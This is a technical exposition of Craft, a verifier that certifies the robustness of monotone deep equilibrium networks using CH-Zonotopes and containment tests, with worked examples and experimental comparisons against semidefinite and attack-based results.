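The first set for which Craft can show containment is often too loose to certify anything. Craft therefore keeps applying abstract steps, relying on a property that Müller and colleagues call fixpoint set preservation: if a set contains the fixpoint of every input in the ball, so does the result of any further sound step. This holds because the solver step for an input x maps its fixpoint z* to itself, so a sound abstract step on a set containing z* must produce a set that also contains z*.

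Müller and colleagues prove that this holds for any convergent solver whose step is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it multiplies the distance between nearby states by at most a bounded factor. If a step moved z*, it would also move every state very close to z* by nearly the same distance, so the solver could never converge to z*.

After containment, the sets no longer have to lie inside one another. This is useful because a smaller input set can produce an output set that is not entirely inside the old one, as can happen with DeepZ's ReLU approximation. For a neuron whose input ranges over [−0.3, 0.7], the bounding lines have a slope of 0.7, and the lower bound at an input of −0.1 is −0.07. If the range shrinks to [−0.1, 0.7], the slope rises to 0.875 and the lower bound at the same input falls to −0.0875. The new approximation is tighter overall but looser at that point. A verifier that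 required nested sets would have to reject such a step, although both sets contain all the fixpoints.

With forward-backward splitting, the verifier may even change the step size α from one step to the next. The step computes

ReLU( (1 − α)z + αa ), with a = Wz + Ux + b.

At a fixpoint, each active neuron has aᵢ = zᵢ, so mixing the two in any proportion gives zᵢ. Each inactive neuron has zᵢ = 0 and aᵢ ≤ 0, so the mixture is at most 0 and ReLU returns 0. The step therefore preserves the fixpoint for every α, including values that would make the solver diverge. Müller and colleagues prove this for α between 0 and 1 and use this result to search for the α that gives the best bound on the score gap.

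Peaceman-Rachford splitting does not allow this, because the auxiliary vector u converges to (1 − α)z + αa, which depends on α. For an inactive neuron with a total input of −1, u converges to −0.1 if α = 0.1 and to −0.2 if α = 0.2. A set of pairs (z, u) found with α = 0.1 may therefore not contain the fixed points for α = 0.2, so Craft keeps α fixed while it uses Peaceman-Rachford splitting. It can switch to forward-backward splitting at any time after containment by discarding u. Switching the other way would require a set for u. A verifier could in principle construct one from the formula (1 − α)z + αa, but it would be somewhat loose.

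### The two phases of Craft

The full algorithm first looks for containment and then for a certificate:

1. Run the ordinary solver on the unperturbed input and take its fixpoint as the starting set, which contains a single point.
2. Rewrite the current set as a simpler one with a limited number of error terms, and enlarge it slightly.
3. Apply abstract steps and check for containment. If there is none, return to step 2.
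4. After containment, apply further abstract steps without simplifying or enlarging. After each one, apply the readout to the set and compute a lower bound on the score gap to every rival class. If all the bounds are positive, return a certificate.

For the first phase, Craft normally uses Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which approaches the fixpoints faster and works over a wider range of step sizes. For the second phase, it uses either Peaceman-Rachford or forward-backward splitting, depending on the network. Forward-backward splitting benefits from the free choice of α, while Peaceman-Rachford splitting sometimes gives tighter sets because it contracts more strongly.

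Craft stops and leaves the result unknown after 500 steps, or earlier if the set becomes a billion units wide in some direction during the first phase or the bounds stop improving during the second. Before containment, even a positive bound on the score gap proves nothing, because the set may not contain all the fixpoints.

### Why enlarging the set helps

The method enlarges the set, even though the goal is to show that it shrinks, because a set that starts from a single point usually has to grow before it can contain all the fixpoints.

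In the two-neuron example with the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05, the verifier applies forward-backward splitting with α = 0.1 to a box of half-width r around the fixpoint of the central input. The damped weights are 0.5 and ±0.1 and the input term varies by ±0.01, so one step gives a half-width of 0.6r + 0.01. Starting from r = 0, the half-widths are 0, 0.01, 0.016, 0.0196 and so on. They increase towards 0.025, the solution of the damped interval equation, without reaching it. Each new box is therefore larger than the previous one and cannot lie inside it, so containment never occurs.

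If the verifier instead adds 0.02 to the half-width before every step, the first step turns 0.02 into 0.022, which is too large for containment. The second step reduces 0.042 to 0.0352, which gives containment.

Mayer proves that this works for any interval step that is a contraction, meaning it brings any two boxes closer together by at least a fixed factor. The enlarged boxes then converge to a box B that equals its own image plus the enlargement. The image of B therefore lies strictly inside B, and the same is true of any box close enough to B, so containment occurs after finitely many steps. In one of Mayer's examples, the step halves an interval and the starting point is 1. Without enlargement, the sequence is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and no point contains the next. Extending the interval by 0.1 at both ends before each step gives containment at the fourth step.

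Enlarging a set cannot lead to containment if the step makes sets wider. In Mayer's counterexample, the step doubles every interval, and no interval of positive width contains its double.

Craft enlarges its sets when it simplifies them. For the fully connected MNIST networks with 40 and 87 neurons, for example, it multiplies the length of each error direction by 1.001 and then adds 0.01. For CIFAR-10 networks, it increases both amounts during the search. Enlarging a set preserves soundness because the larger set contains the smaller one, and the second phase removes most of the added looseness.

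Widening in Kleene iteration also enlarges sets, but it does so to force a growing sequence of sets to end. Craft's sequence need not grow, since successive sets may overlap without either containing the other. Craft enlarges a set so that the next one has room to fit inside it.

### The two-neuron example

The box of half-width 0.042 leads to containment, and a zonotope describes the result of that step exactly. Let d₁ and d₂ be the error terms of the box, and e₁ and e₂ those of the input. Both neurons stay active, so ReLU changes nothing, and the new set is

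z₁ = 0.1231 + 0.0210d₁ − 0.0042d₂ + 0.005e₁ + 0.005e₂,
z₂ = 0.0846 + 0.0042d₁ + 0.0210d₂ − 0.005e₁ + 0.005e₂.

The output z₁ − z₂ is then 0.0385 + 0.0168d₁ − 0.0252d₂ + 0.01e₁, whose lowest value is −0.0135. The set contains every fixpoint, but it does not yet certify the ball because this lowest value is negative.

In the second phase, every step can reuse the same e₁ and e₂ for the input. This was an error when looking for containment, but it is sound now because the verifier only has to preserve each fixpoint together with its own input. The terms with d₁ and d₂ describe the verifier's arbitrary starting box, and they shrink with every step. The table gives the lowest output for two choices of step size.

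| Steps after containment | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0135 | −0.0135 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0132 |
| 3 | 0.0132 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0138 | 0.0153 |
| Exact minimum | 0.0154 | 0.0154 |

One step with either step size is enough to certify the ball. Further steps bring the output interval as close as desired to the exact range. Changing α from 0.1 to 0.2 after containment speeds this up because the terms with d₁ and d₂ then shrink by a factor of five per step instead of about two.

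The result is exact in the limit only because no neuron is active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others. If one were, each step would have to approximate its ReLU, and the sets would generally remain larger than the exact set of fixpoints.

### A program for square roots

The same method applies to other programs that compute fixpoints. Müller and colleagues test it on a Householder iteration, which computes 1/√x by repeating

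h = 1 − xs², s ← s + s(0.5h + 0.375h²)

until s² is within 10⁻⁸ of 1/x. At s = 1/√x, h is zero and s stops changing. They start from s = 1/8, let x range over an interval, and use zonotopes for both Craft and Kleene iteration. The table gives the resulting ranges for √x.

| Method | x from 16 to 20 | x from 16 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [4, 4.472] | [4, 5] |
| Craft | [3.983, 4.493] | [3.887, 5.104] |
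| Kleene iteration | [3.738, 4.520] | [0, ∞) |

For the smaller interval, Kleene iteration analyzes the stopping test imprecisely, so it has to keep every state at which it cannot rule out that the program stops. Its range for √x is about 1.7 times as wide as the exact one, while Craft's is 8% wider. For the larger interval, Kleene iteration's joined sets grow without limit, but Craft reaches containment, and its range extends beyond the exact one by little more than 0.1 at either end. Kleene iteration took 30 steps for the smaller interval, while Craft took 10 for the smaller and 18 for the larger.

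This program also shows why Müller and colleagues state their theorem for sets that follow an actual run of the solver. The update has other fixpoints, including s = 0 and s ≈ 1.53/√x, so a set can map into itself without containing 1/√x, as {0} does. The proof works here because the sets contain the states of runs that start from 1/8, and those runs converge to 1/√x for every x in the interval. This precaution is unnecessary for a monDEQ because every run converges to its only fixpoint.

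### When the method finds no containment

A monDEQ's solver converges for every input, and the Lipschitz bound ensures that the fixpoints of a bounded ball form a bounded set. If the verifier could compute sets exactly, they would therefore converge to the set of fixpoints. Müller and colleagues point out that convergence doesn't guarantee containment, since the sets can converge without any of them lying inside an earlier one, as the growing boxes did before the enlargement.

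With approximate sets, the sequence may not converge. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with two state variables and no activation function. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85 and adds a multiple of an input between −ε and ε. The true states stay within about 4.7ε of zero. But a box enclosing a square rotated by 45 degrees must be √2 times as wide as the square. Since √2 · 0.85 is about 1.2, the box grows by about 20% per step, in addition to the new input. After 50 steps its half-width is more than 22,000ε. Enlarging the box cannot produce containment, because larger boxes grow too.

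Comparing sets several steps apart can solve this problem. Two steps of the example rotate a set by 90 degrees and scale it by 0.72. A box rotated by 90 degrees fits in a box of the same size, so a verifier that computes both steps exactly before enclosing the result in a box will find containment if it starts from a large enough box. Goubault and Putot use the same idea for their filter. The absolute row sums of its transition matrix exceed 1, but those of the matrix's fifth power do not. This lets them prove that their analysis gives finite bounds if it applies a join only after every fifth pass. Craft also applies several steps between simplifications, and it compares the result with up to ten earlier sets.

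Besides rotation, every ReLU whose input sign is undecided also widens the sets. Wider sets leave more signs undecided, so a large perturbation ball can make the sets keep widening. For a general monDEQ, no known condition comparable to the contraction Mayer assumes rules this out in advance. In practice, Craft with Peaceman-Rachford splitting reached containment for every test image, but the sets were often too loose for a certificate.

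Deciding exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is computationally hard, so Craft uses a faster test that can miss containment but never reports it falsely. After a miss, the verifier continues to search even though it already has a set that contains every fixpoint. If no later comparison succeeds, it returns no certificate.

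## The zonotope shape that makes the containment test affordable

Craft may compare sets of states hundreds of times before it certifies a single image, so the comparisons must be fast. Craft must also apply up to 500 solver steps to these sets, in a space with at least one dimension per neuron, without making them much larger than necessary. Müller and colleagues found that no shape commonly used for neural networks meets all three requirements, so they designed the CH-Zonotope (short for Containing-Hybrid-Zonotope).

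### How the usual shapes fail

Boxes need the least computation. With p neurons, one solver step takes on the order of p² operations, and a containment test only compares the endpoints of p intervals. But boxes are too loose. In the two-neuron example, even the tightest box around the fixpoints cannot certify the ball of radius 0.05.

Zonotopes are precise enough, but their error terms accumulate, so each step takes longer than the last. Comparing two such sets is harder still.

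Many feedforward verifiers use polyhedra that bound each neuron between two linear functions of the network's input. These bounds are usually tighter than zonotopes and take about as long to compute. However, a containment test compares only sets of states, so the verifier would first have to eliminate the input by projection, which is co-NP-hard.

The table gives the order of magnitude of the number of operations, for p neurons and L solver steps.

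| Shape | L solver steps | Containment test | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Lp² | p | too low |
| Zonotope | L²p³ | exact: co-NP-complete; approximate: p⁶ to L³p⁶ | high |
| Linear bounds | L²p³ | co-NP-hard projection first | usually higher than zonotopes |
| CH-Zonotope | Lp³ | p³ | close to zonotopes |

### Why comparing zonotopes is hard

One way to show that a set lies inside a polytope is to check it against each of the polytope's faces. A zonotope can have far too many faces for this, about 2 · 10²³ with 80 error directions in 40 dimensions. Deciding whether a set lies inside a zonotope is co-NP-complete. This means that a "no" has a short proof (a point of the set that lies outside the zonotope), but nobody knows an efficient way to decide every case.

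Another way to test containment is to compare how far the two zonotopes extend in every direction v. A zonotope centred at zero with error directions g₁, …, g_k extends a distance proportional to |vᵀg₁| + … + |vᵀg_k|, and the outer zonotope contains the inner one if the inner sum never exceeds the outer sum. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), the inner sum minus the outer sum is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input v, and containment means that its output is never positive. An exact test would therefore require Craft to solve another network verification problem at every comparison.

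*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to show that the problem is hard even in terms of the dimension alone. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better than enumerating vertices, which takes time exponential in the dimension.

Approximation helps only partly. In *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) give a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct up to a factor on the order of √(d/log d) in d dimensions, the best factor they know of. For d = 200 this is about 6, ignoring constant factors, so the algorithm could confirm containment only for sets several times smaller than the outer one. It is also randomised and has a small chance of wrongly reporting containment, which is unacceptable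 in a certificate.

Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) give a more useful test, from control theory, in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. They write each inner error direction, and the shift between the two centres, as a combination of the outer error directions. The inner set is contained if, for each outer direction, the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most 1. When the outer set has more than p directions, many combinations are possible, so a linear program has to search for one that meets this condition.

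This test is sound but can miss containment. Sadraddini and Tedrake tried it on over 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions. In nearly 98% of cases, shrinking the inner set by less than 1% was enough for the test to succeed whenever containment held, and no case needed more than 10%. But for the worst case, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove only that the required shrinkage is at most a factor of √m, where m is the number of error directions in the inner set.

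The main obstacle for Craft is the size of the linear program, which has a variable for every pair of an inner and an outer direction. This leads to the p⁶ in the table. For 200 neurons, p⁶ is 6.4 · 10¹³, while p³ is 8 · 10⁶.

Both papers also note that the test is exact when the outer error directions are linearly independent. If there are exactly p of them, the outer set is a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram. Each inner direction can then be written as a combination of the outer ones in only one way, so a matrix inverse replaces the linear program.

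### A parallelotope plus a box

A CH-Zonotope is a set of the form

z = a + Aν + diag(b)η,

where a is the centre and the entries of ν and η range independently over [−1, 1]. The columns of A are error directions, as in an ordinary zonotope, and the nonnegative vector b adds a box. (These symbols are unrelated to the A and b in the network's own equations.) Müller and colleagues call the set proper if A is square and invertible. Only the outer set in a comparison has to be proper.

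The box lets a proper CH-Zonotope use 2p error terms instead of a parallelotope's p. It also suits ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so adds errors parallel to the coordinate axes.

An affine map z ↦ Mz + s generally tilts the box, so the verifier first turns the box into ordinary error directions:

A ← M[A, diag(b)], b ← 0, a ← Ma + s.

This is exact but adds up to p columns to A. In a solver step, the uncertainty in the input adds further columns.

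For ReLU, let l and u be the lowest and highest values that a neuron's input takes in the set. If l ≥ 0, nothing changes, and if u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Otherwise the verifier picks a slope λ between 0 and 1 and traps ReLU between the line λt and the same line raised by 2μ, where

μ = (1 − λ)u/2 if λ ≤ u/(u − l), and μ = −λl/2 otherwise.

The distance between ReLU and the lower line is greatest at one end of the range, and the two cases correspond to the two ends. Taking the line halfway between the bounds, the verifier multiplies the neuron's row of A by λ and updates its entries of b and a:

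b ← λb + μ, a ← λa + μ.

The published formula omits the λ in front of a. Setting λ = u/(u − l) minimises the area between the lines and gives DeepZ's rule, except that the new error goes into the box instead of a new column. For the range [−0.3, 0.7], a slope of 0.5 raises μ from 0.105 to 0.175, but the verifier can still use that slope when a weaker dependence on the neuron's input leads to a better final bound. Other activations, such as tanh and sigmoid, need their own bounding lines, which Müller and colleagues expect to be easy to adapt from existing zonotope verifiers.

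### Consolidating the error terms

After a few solver steps, A has many more columns than rows. Error consolidation replaces it with an invertible matrix whose parallelotope contains everything that the old columns could produce. Given any p independent directions as the columns of a matrix Ã, the new error matrix is

Ã diag(c), with c = |Ã⁻¹A|1,

where 1 is the vector of ones. Each column of Ã⁻¹A expresses one old error direction in the new basis. Adding up absolute values along each row gives the furthest that all the old terms together can move the state along one new direction, and c stretches that direction to match. (The published formula scales the rows of Ã, but the proof scales its columns, which is correct.) The box b stays as it is.

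For example, take the error directions (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the new basis (1, 1), (1, −1). In this basis,

(3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1),
(1, 3) = 2(1, 1) − 1(1, −1),
(2, 2) = 2(1, 1) + 0(1, −1).

The absolute values add up to c = (6, 2), so the new error directions are (6, 6) and (2, −2). The original zonotope has an area of 64, and the new parallelogram has an area of 96. Using the coordinate axes as the basis would have given a square box of area 144.

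The basis in this example comes from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the columns of A vary most and least. As *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) explains, the aim is to use coordinates in which the zonotope is closer to a box, so that enclosing it in a box loses less precision. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff proposed the method in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (2017). According to Müller and colleagues, it gave the tightest results among the methods that remain practical in high dimensions.

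Principal directions are not always the best basis. In the example, using (3, 1) and (1, 3) as the basis gives c = (1.5, 1.5) and an area of only 72. But principal directions are perpendicular, which makes Ã easy to invert, and finding them does not require a search through subsets of columns. Craft reuses them for 30 solver steps before computing new ones.

Consolidation is a stronger version of a common operation in control theory, where programs that track a system's possible states also accumulate error terms and repeatedly have to reduce their number. As *RAZeR* (2026) describes, these programs can keep some error directions unchanged and reduce only the rest. This loses less precision, but if more than p directions remain, A has no inverse and the quick containment test can't be used.

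Craft must also keep every entry of c nonzero, since a direction of length zero would make the new matrix singular. An entry could be zero if, for example, a neuron is inactive throughout the set. Craft usually adds a small amount to every length to help find containment, and this also prevents zero entries.

### The containment inequality

Let a, A and b describe a proper outer set, and a′, A′ and b′ the inner set. The inner set is contained if

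|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹diag(max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b))|1 ≤ 1

holds in every row.

The first term is the consolidation formula with the outer set's own directions as the basis. It measures how much of each outer direction's length the inner error directions use. A value of 0.8 in a row means that they use at most 80% of that length.

The second term accounts for the boxes and centres. In each coordinate, the inner box reaches at most |a′ − a| + b′ from the outer centre, and the outer box covers up to b of this. For example, if the outer box has a half-width of 1, the inner box has a half-width of 0.5 and the centres differ by 0.4, the inner box reaches 0.9 and the outer box covers it completely. If the inner half-width is instead 1.2 and the centres differ by 0.2, the inner box reaches 1.4. The outer error directions have to cover the remaining 0.4, and the second term adds the share of each direction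 needed to do this.

The test consists of a matrix inverse and matrix products, so for k inner error directions it takes on the order of p²(p + k) operations. Frequent consolidation keeps k within a fixed multiple of p plus the number of input error terms. When k is proportional to p, the operation count is on the order of p³, as the table shows.

In the two-neuron example, a tilted square shows containment for the ball of radius 0.05. Place it at the fixpoint of the central input, with no box and with

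A = [[0.018, 0.012], [−0.012, 0.018]].

Both neurons stay active during one step of forward-backward splitting with α = 0.1, which gives

A′ = [[0.0102, 0.0042, 0.005, 0.005], [−0.0042, 0.0102, −0.005, 0.005]].

The last two columns come from the input. The centre stays where it is and there are no boxes, so the second term is zero. The first requires

A⁻¹A′ ≈ [[0.5, −0.1, 0.321, 0.064], [0.1, 0.5, −0.064, 0.321]].

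The absolute values in each row sum to about 0.985, which is below 1, so the new set contains every fixpoint. Its lowest output is 0.0385 − 0.0304 = 0.0081, which certifies the ball at once. The outer square's lowest output is also positive, at 0.0025, although no box around the fixpoints has a positive lowest output.

The square's sides point in the directions the fixpoint moves when x₁ or x₂ changes. We know these directions here from the exact solution. Principal component analysis would not have singled them out, because the errors in this small network spread equally in all directions, which makes every perpendicular basis equally good by its criterion.

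### How the test can miss containment

For two sets with the same centre and no boxes, the inequality is exact. With boxes, it can reject a true containment even in one dimension. Suppose the outer set has A = 1 and b = 1, which gives the interval [−2, 2], and the inner set has A′ = 1.5 and b′ = 0, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The outer interval contains the inner one, but the first term is 1.5, so the test fails. This happens because the test doesn't use the outer box to help cover the inner error directions, although it does use the outer error directions to help cover the inner box. Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear program would find this containment by dividing the 1.5 equally between the two outer terms.

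A shift between the centres causes another loss because the inequality treats the shift as a box that extends equally in both directions along each axis. The actual shift is a single vector, and its coordinates may partly cancel when expressed in the outer basis.

These losses are small in practice. Müller and colleagues compared the two tests on a 40-neuron network with forward-backward splitting. They ran Craft on 100 images until its test succeeded, then measured how much larger the inner set could be before the linear program failed. Craft's test was only 1.8% less precise on average and more than 10,000 times faster. A single linear program took over 500 seconds on average, so the hundreds of comparisons needed for one image would have taken more than a day.

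### Why feedforward verifiers never needed it

A verifier for a feedforward network doesn't need to check whether one set lies inside another. After the last layer, it only needs a lower bound on the score gap, which for a zonotope means adding up absolute values. With few layers, the accumulated error terms also stay manageable. Designers could therefore choose shapes for their precision and for how quickly they can be propagated through a layer.

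A monDEQ uses a loop instead of a list of layers, and Craft's proof depends on comparing two passes through that loop. This is why the best available test came from control theory, where engineers need to show that the states of systems that run in loops stay within a safe set.

Craft needs an invertible A only for the containment test. After containment, it can let the columns of A accumulate and treat the remaining solver steps like the layers of a feedforward network.

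## What the set-based verifier certifies in experiments

Müller and colleagues tested Craft on seven monDEQs: the 87-neuron network of Chen and colleagues and six of their own. They trained with m = 20 and no robustness term in the objective. For each network, they used a single graphics card to try to certify an ℓ∞ ball around each of the first 100 test images, with radius 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They also ran PGD attacks within the same balls.

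| Network | Neurons | Correct | Withstood attack | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 96 | 73 | 24 | 13.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
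| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

On the fully connected MNIST networks, Craft certified between a third and a half of the images that withstood the attack. Larger networks seem harder to certify, but 100 images are too few to be sure. If Craft certifies 30 of the 100, the share it would certify on the whole test set could plausibly be from 22% to 40%.

The result for convolutional networks is much clearer, and it surprised Müller and colleagues. The convolutional MNIST network has over three times as many neurons as the largest fully connected network, yet Craft certified 68 images, 85% of those that withstood the attack. On CIFAR-10 the figure is 91%. The number of neurons is therefore not the main limit on Craft's precision. The settings for the convolutional MNIST network show that Craft reached containment without enlarging any sets, so its solver steps may shrink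 sets more reliably there than on the fully connected networks.

### Compared with the semidefinite method

Müller and colleagues compared Craft with the Robustness Model, the most precise of the three semidefinite models, on the two networks small enough for that model to handle.

| Neurons | Radius | Withstood attack | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, Craft | Seconds, semidefinite | Seconds, Craft |
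|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 402 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 95 | 88 | 94 | 358 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 36 | 196 | 17.2 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 29 | 5 | 8 | 121 | 21.3 |
| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1,388 | 1.4 |
| 87 | 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 1,187 | 2.7 |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 | 600 | 15.8 |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 5 | 388 | 14.5 |

Craft certified at least as many images as the other method in every row. Its largest lead was on the 40-neuron network at a radius of 0.05, where it certified twice as many. At a radius of 0.1, neither method certified any images on either network.

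The paper's abstract reports that Craft is two orders of magnitude faster than the semidefinite method and has 25% higher certified accuracy. The 25% is a relative gain and fits the result for the 87-neuron network at radius 0.05, where Craft certified 30 of 100 images and the semidefinite method certified 24. The speed advantage depends heavily on the radius. At 0.01, Craft was about 400 times faster on the smaller network and 1,000 times faster on the larger. At 0.05, it was 11 and 38 times faster. Craft stops as soon as it has a certificate, so easy images take about a second, while hard ones take many more steps. The semidefinite method is faster on hard images than on easy ones, probably because it can stop at the first rival class it fails to rule out.

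Lipschitz bounds do far worse than Craft on these ℓ∞ balls. On the 87-neuron network at a radius of 0.01, Craft certified 99 images and the Lipschitz Model of Chen and colleagues certified 24. Müller and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 50% on MNIST for the global bound of Pabbaraju and colleagues, measured on a different network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. An ℓ2 ball of that radius contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.0071.

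### Which parts of Craft matter

Müller and colleagues removed or changed one part of Craft at a time and reran it on the 87-neuron network to see which parts its certificates depend on.

| Version of Craft | Containment found | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 100 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Boxes only | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No box in the CH-Zonotope | 100 | 30 | 23.2 |
| Final set must also show containment | 100 | 0 | 7.1 |
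| No enlargement | 50 | 9 | 18.9 |
| Peaceman-Rachford only | 100 | 27 | 4.1 |
| Forward-backward only | 100 | 26 | 8.0 |
| No slope optimisation | 100 | 24 | 7.8 |
| Less slope optimisation | 100 | 27 | 13.9 |

Two of the changes leave no certificates. With boxes alone, Craft quickly finds containment for every image, but the boxes are too loose to certify any of them, as in the two-neuron example. The other change requires containment of the same set that Craft uses for the certificate. Craft can detect containment only while its sets are still loose, so all 30 certificates depend on the steps that tighten the set afterwards.

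Enlargement matters almost as much. Without it, Craft found no containment for half the images and certified only 9. The box in the CH-Zonotope adds no certificates on this network, but it makes the search less sensitive to the step size α. Müller and colleagues found no α for which forward-backward splitting led to containment without the box.

Even with the box, forward-backward splitting on its own found containment only for step sizes above 0.0125. Müller and colleagues guarantee convergence only up to that limit, so they claim no formal guarantee for the method's 26 certificates. The argument from Brouwer's theorem would cover only the certificates that rest on containment after a single step.

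Slope optimisation adjusts the lines that bound each undecided ReLU. For images that are already close to a certificate, Craft unrolls 40 solver steps and runs 200 steps of gradient descent to choose a slope for each neuron in each solver step. This raises the number of certified images from 24 to 30. The semidefinite method also certified 24, so Craft's entire lead in certified images on this network at this radius comes from slope optimisation. Even without the optimisation, Craft is faster than the semidefinite method, taking 8 seconds per image instead of 600.

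Müller and colleagues also checked how much precision Craft loses by simplifying its sets. They recorded the solver steps from a normal run and repeated them with ordinary zonotopes, without simplification or containment tests. The resulting bounds prove nothing, since there is no containment, but they show what Craft could gain from keeping every error term. For images that Craft had failed to certify, the two sets of bounds were practically identical, and ordinary zonotopes would not have certified any of them. On the 40-neuron network, simplification also made Craft almost five times faster.

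The remaining looseness must come mostly from the ReLUs, because zonotopes represent the linear part of each step exactly. Complete verifiers for feedforward networks reduce this kind of looseness by splitting on the signs of neurons. Craft does not, but it can split the input region when a network has few inputs.

### Splitting the input space of a collision-avoidance network

Müller and colleagues did this for a network that advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. Its three inputs are the two coordinates of the other aircraft's relative position and its relative heading. Its five possible outputs are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The training data came from a large table, which its designers had computed by solving a decision problem for many parameter settings. Müller and colleagues trained a monDEQ with 100 neurons to replace the table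 with a smaller, continuous function.

The goal was to certify regions that together cover the whole input space, instead of small balls around test inputs. If Craft fails on a region, it splits the region into smaller ones and tries again. Smaller regions leave fewer ReLUs undecided, so the bounds are tighter. In this way, Craft certified the network's advice on 82.8% of the relevant input space.

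A certificate of this kind means that the network gives the same advice throughout a region, not that the advice is safe or matches the table. A region that straddles a boundary between two kinds of advice cannot be certified, so some of the space must remain uncertified. Müller and colleagues plotted a thin slice, with headings between −90.5° and −89.5°, and most of the uncertified area lay along such boundaries, as they expected.

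They also found, but did not explain, a small uncertified pocket in the middle of an area where the network is certified to advise a strong right turn. The network may give different advice somewhere in the pocket, which would be a defect, or Craft's bounds may be too loose there. Running the network on many points in the pocket could confirm the first explanation by finding different advice. If every point gave the same advice, splitting the pocket further might produce the missing certificates.

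Splitting the input range into smaller regions is impractical for images. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, compared with 8 for three inputs.

### How far to trust the attack figures

On the 87-neuron network, 45 images withstood the attack at a radius of 0.05 but were not certified. The number of images that withstand an attack is only an upper bound on the number that are robust, and a weak attack makes that bound looser.

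The attack was fairly strong by the usual standards. For each image, it targeted every wrong class in turn, with 20 restarts and 50 PGD steps, and began with a phase that spread the starting points over different outputs.

PGD uses the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, but a DEQ has no layers to backpropagate through. The usual solution is to differentiate implicitly, as in training, but with respect to the input instead of the weights. An alternative is to apply a few more damped steps of f to the solver's final state and backpropagate through those.

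The implicit formula gives the correct gradient only at a fixpoint. In the two-neuron example at (0.2, 0.5), the true gradient of the output is (10/26, −2/26). A ball of radius 0.1 is not safe, because an attacker who lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.1 each gets an output of −0.2/26, which changes the prediction. Suppose the program uses plain iteration, which does not converge here, and stops at the state (0.7, 0.3). Both ReLUs have negative arguments there, so their slopes are zero and the formula gives a zero gradient. The attacker then has no direction to move in, and the input looks robust.

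The same thing happens in large networks. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained general DEQs, without the monotone constraint, against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. One of them allowed its solver only 8 iterations, after which the relative residual was still above 0.75, so the state was nowhere near a fixpoint. They attacked it within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

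| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| Random search without gradients | 5.95% |

The attack raised accuracy when it used the implicit gradient, and taking a hundred times as many steps did not help. A random search that used only the network's outputs showed that the network was barely robust.

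Yang and colleagues found a related problem even in a DEQ whose solver was allowed 50 iterations. When the classifier's output was computed from an early solver state instead of the final one, accuracy was 75.25% under an attack that used the gradient at the final state. It fell to 12.44% when the attack used estimated gradients at the intermediate states. Their best defence averages the solver's states. With this defence, a DEQ with about as many parameters as a ResNet-18 kept 47.12% accuracy after they had tried all their attacks, compared with 48.51% for the ResNet-18. General DEQs are therefore about as robust as ordinary networks when the attacks work properly.

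The figures for Craft's test networks are probably less misleading. A monDEQ with a suitable splitting method reaches its fixpoint, and these networks read their answer from the final state. They were also trained normally. Yang and colleagues saw the worst effects in DEQs trained against attacks, whereas standard PGD reduced an ordinarily trained DEQ to 0% accuracy. However, Müller and colleagues do not specify which gradient their attack used or report a gradient-free attack as a check.

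On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, Craft certified 29 images and 32 withstood the attack, so between 29 and 32 images are robust, and neither the verifier nor the attack can have missed more than three. On the 87-neuron MNIST network, the range is 30 to 75. The experiments cannot show how much of that gap is due to the verifier failing to certify robust images and how much is due to the attack failing to find adversarial examples.

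### Newer verifiers and larger networks

Craft's results from 2023 still appear to be the best for general monDEQs. Later work on certifying equilibrium models has mostly pursued other goals. Gao and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* aims to guarantee that a program computes the chosen fixpoint accurately, not to certify perturbation balls.

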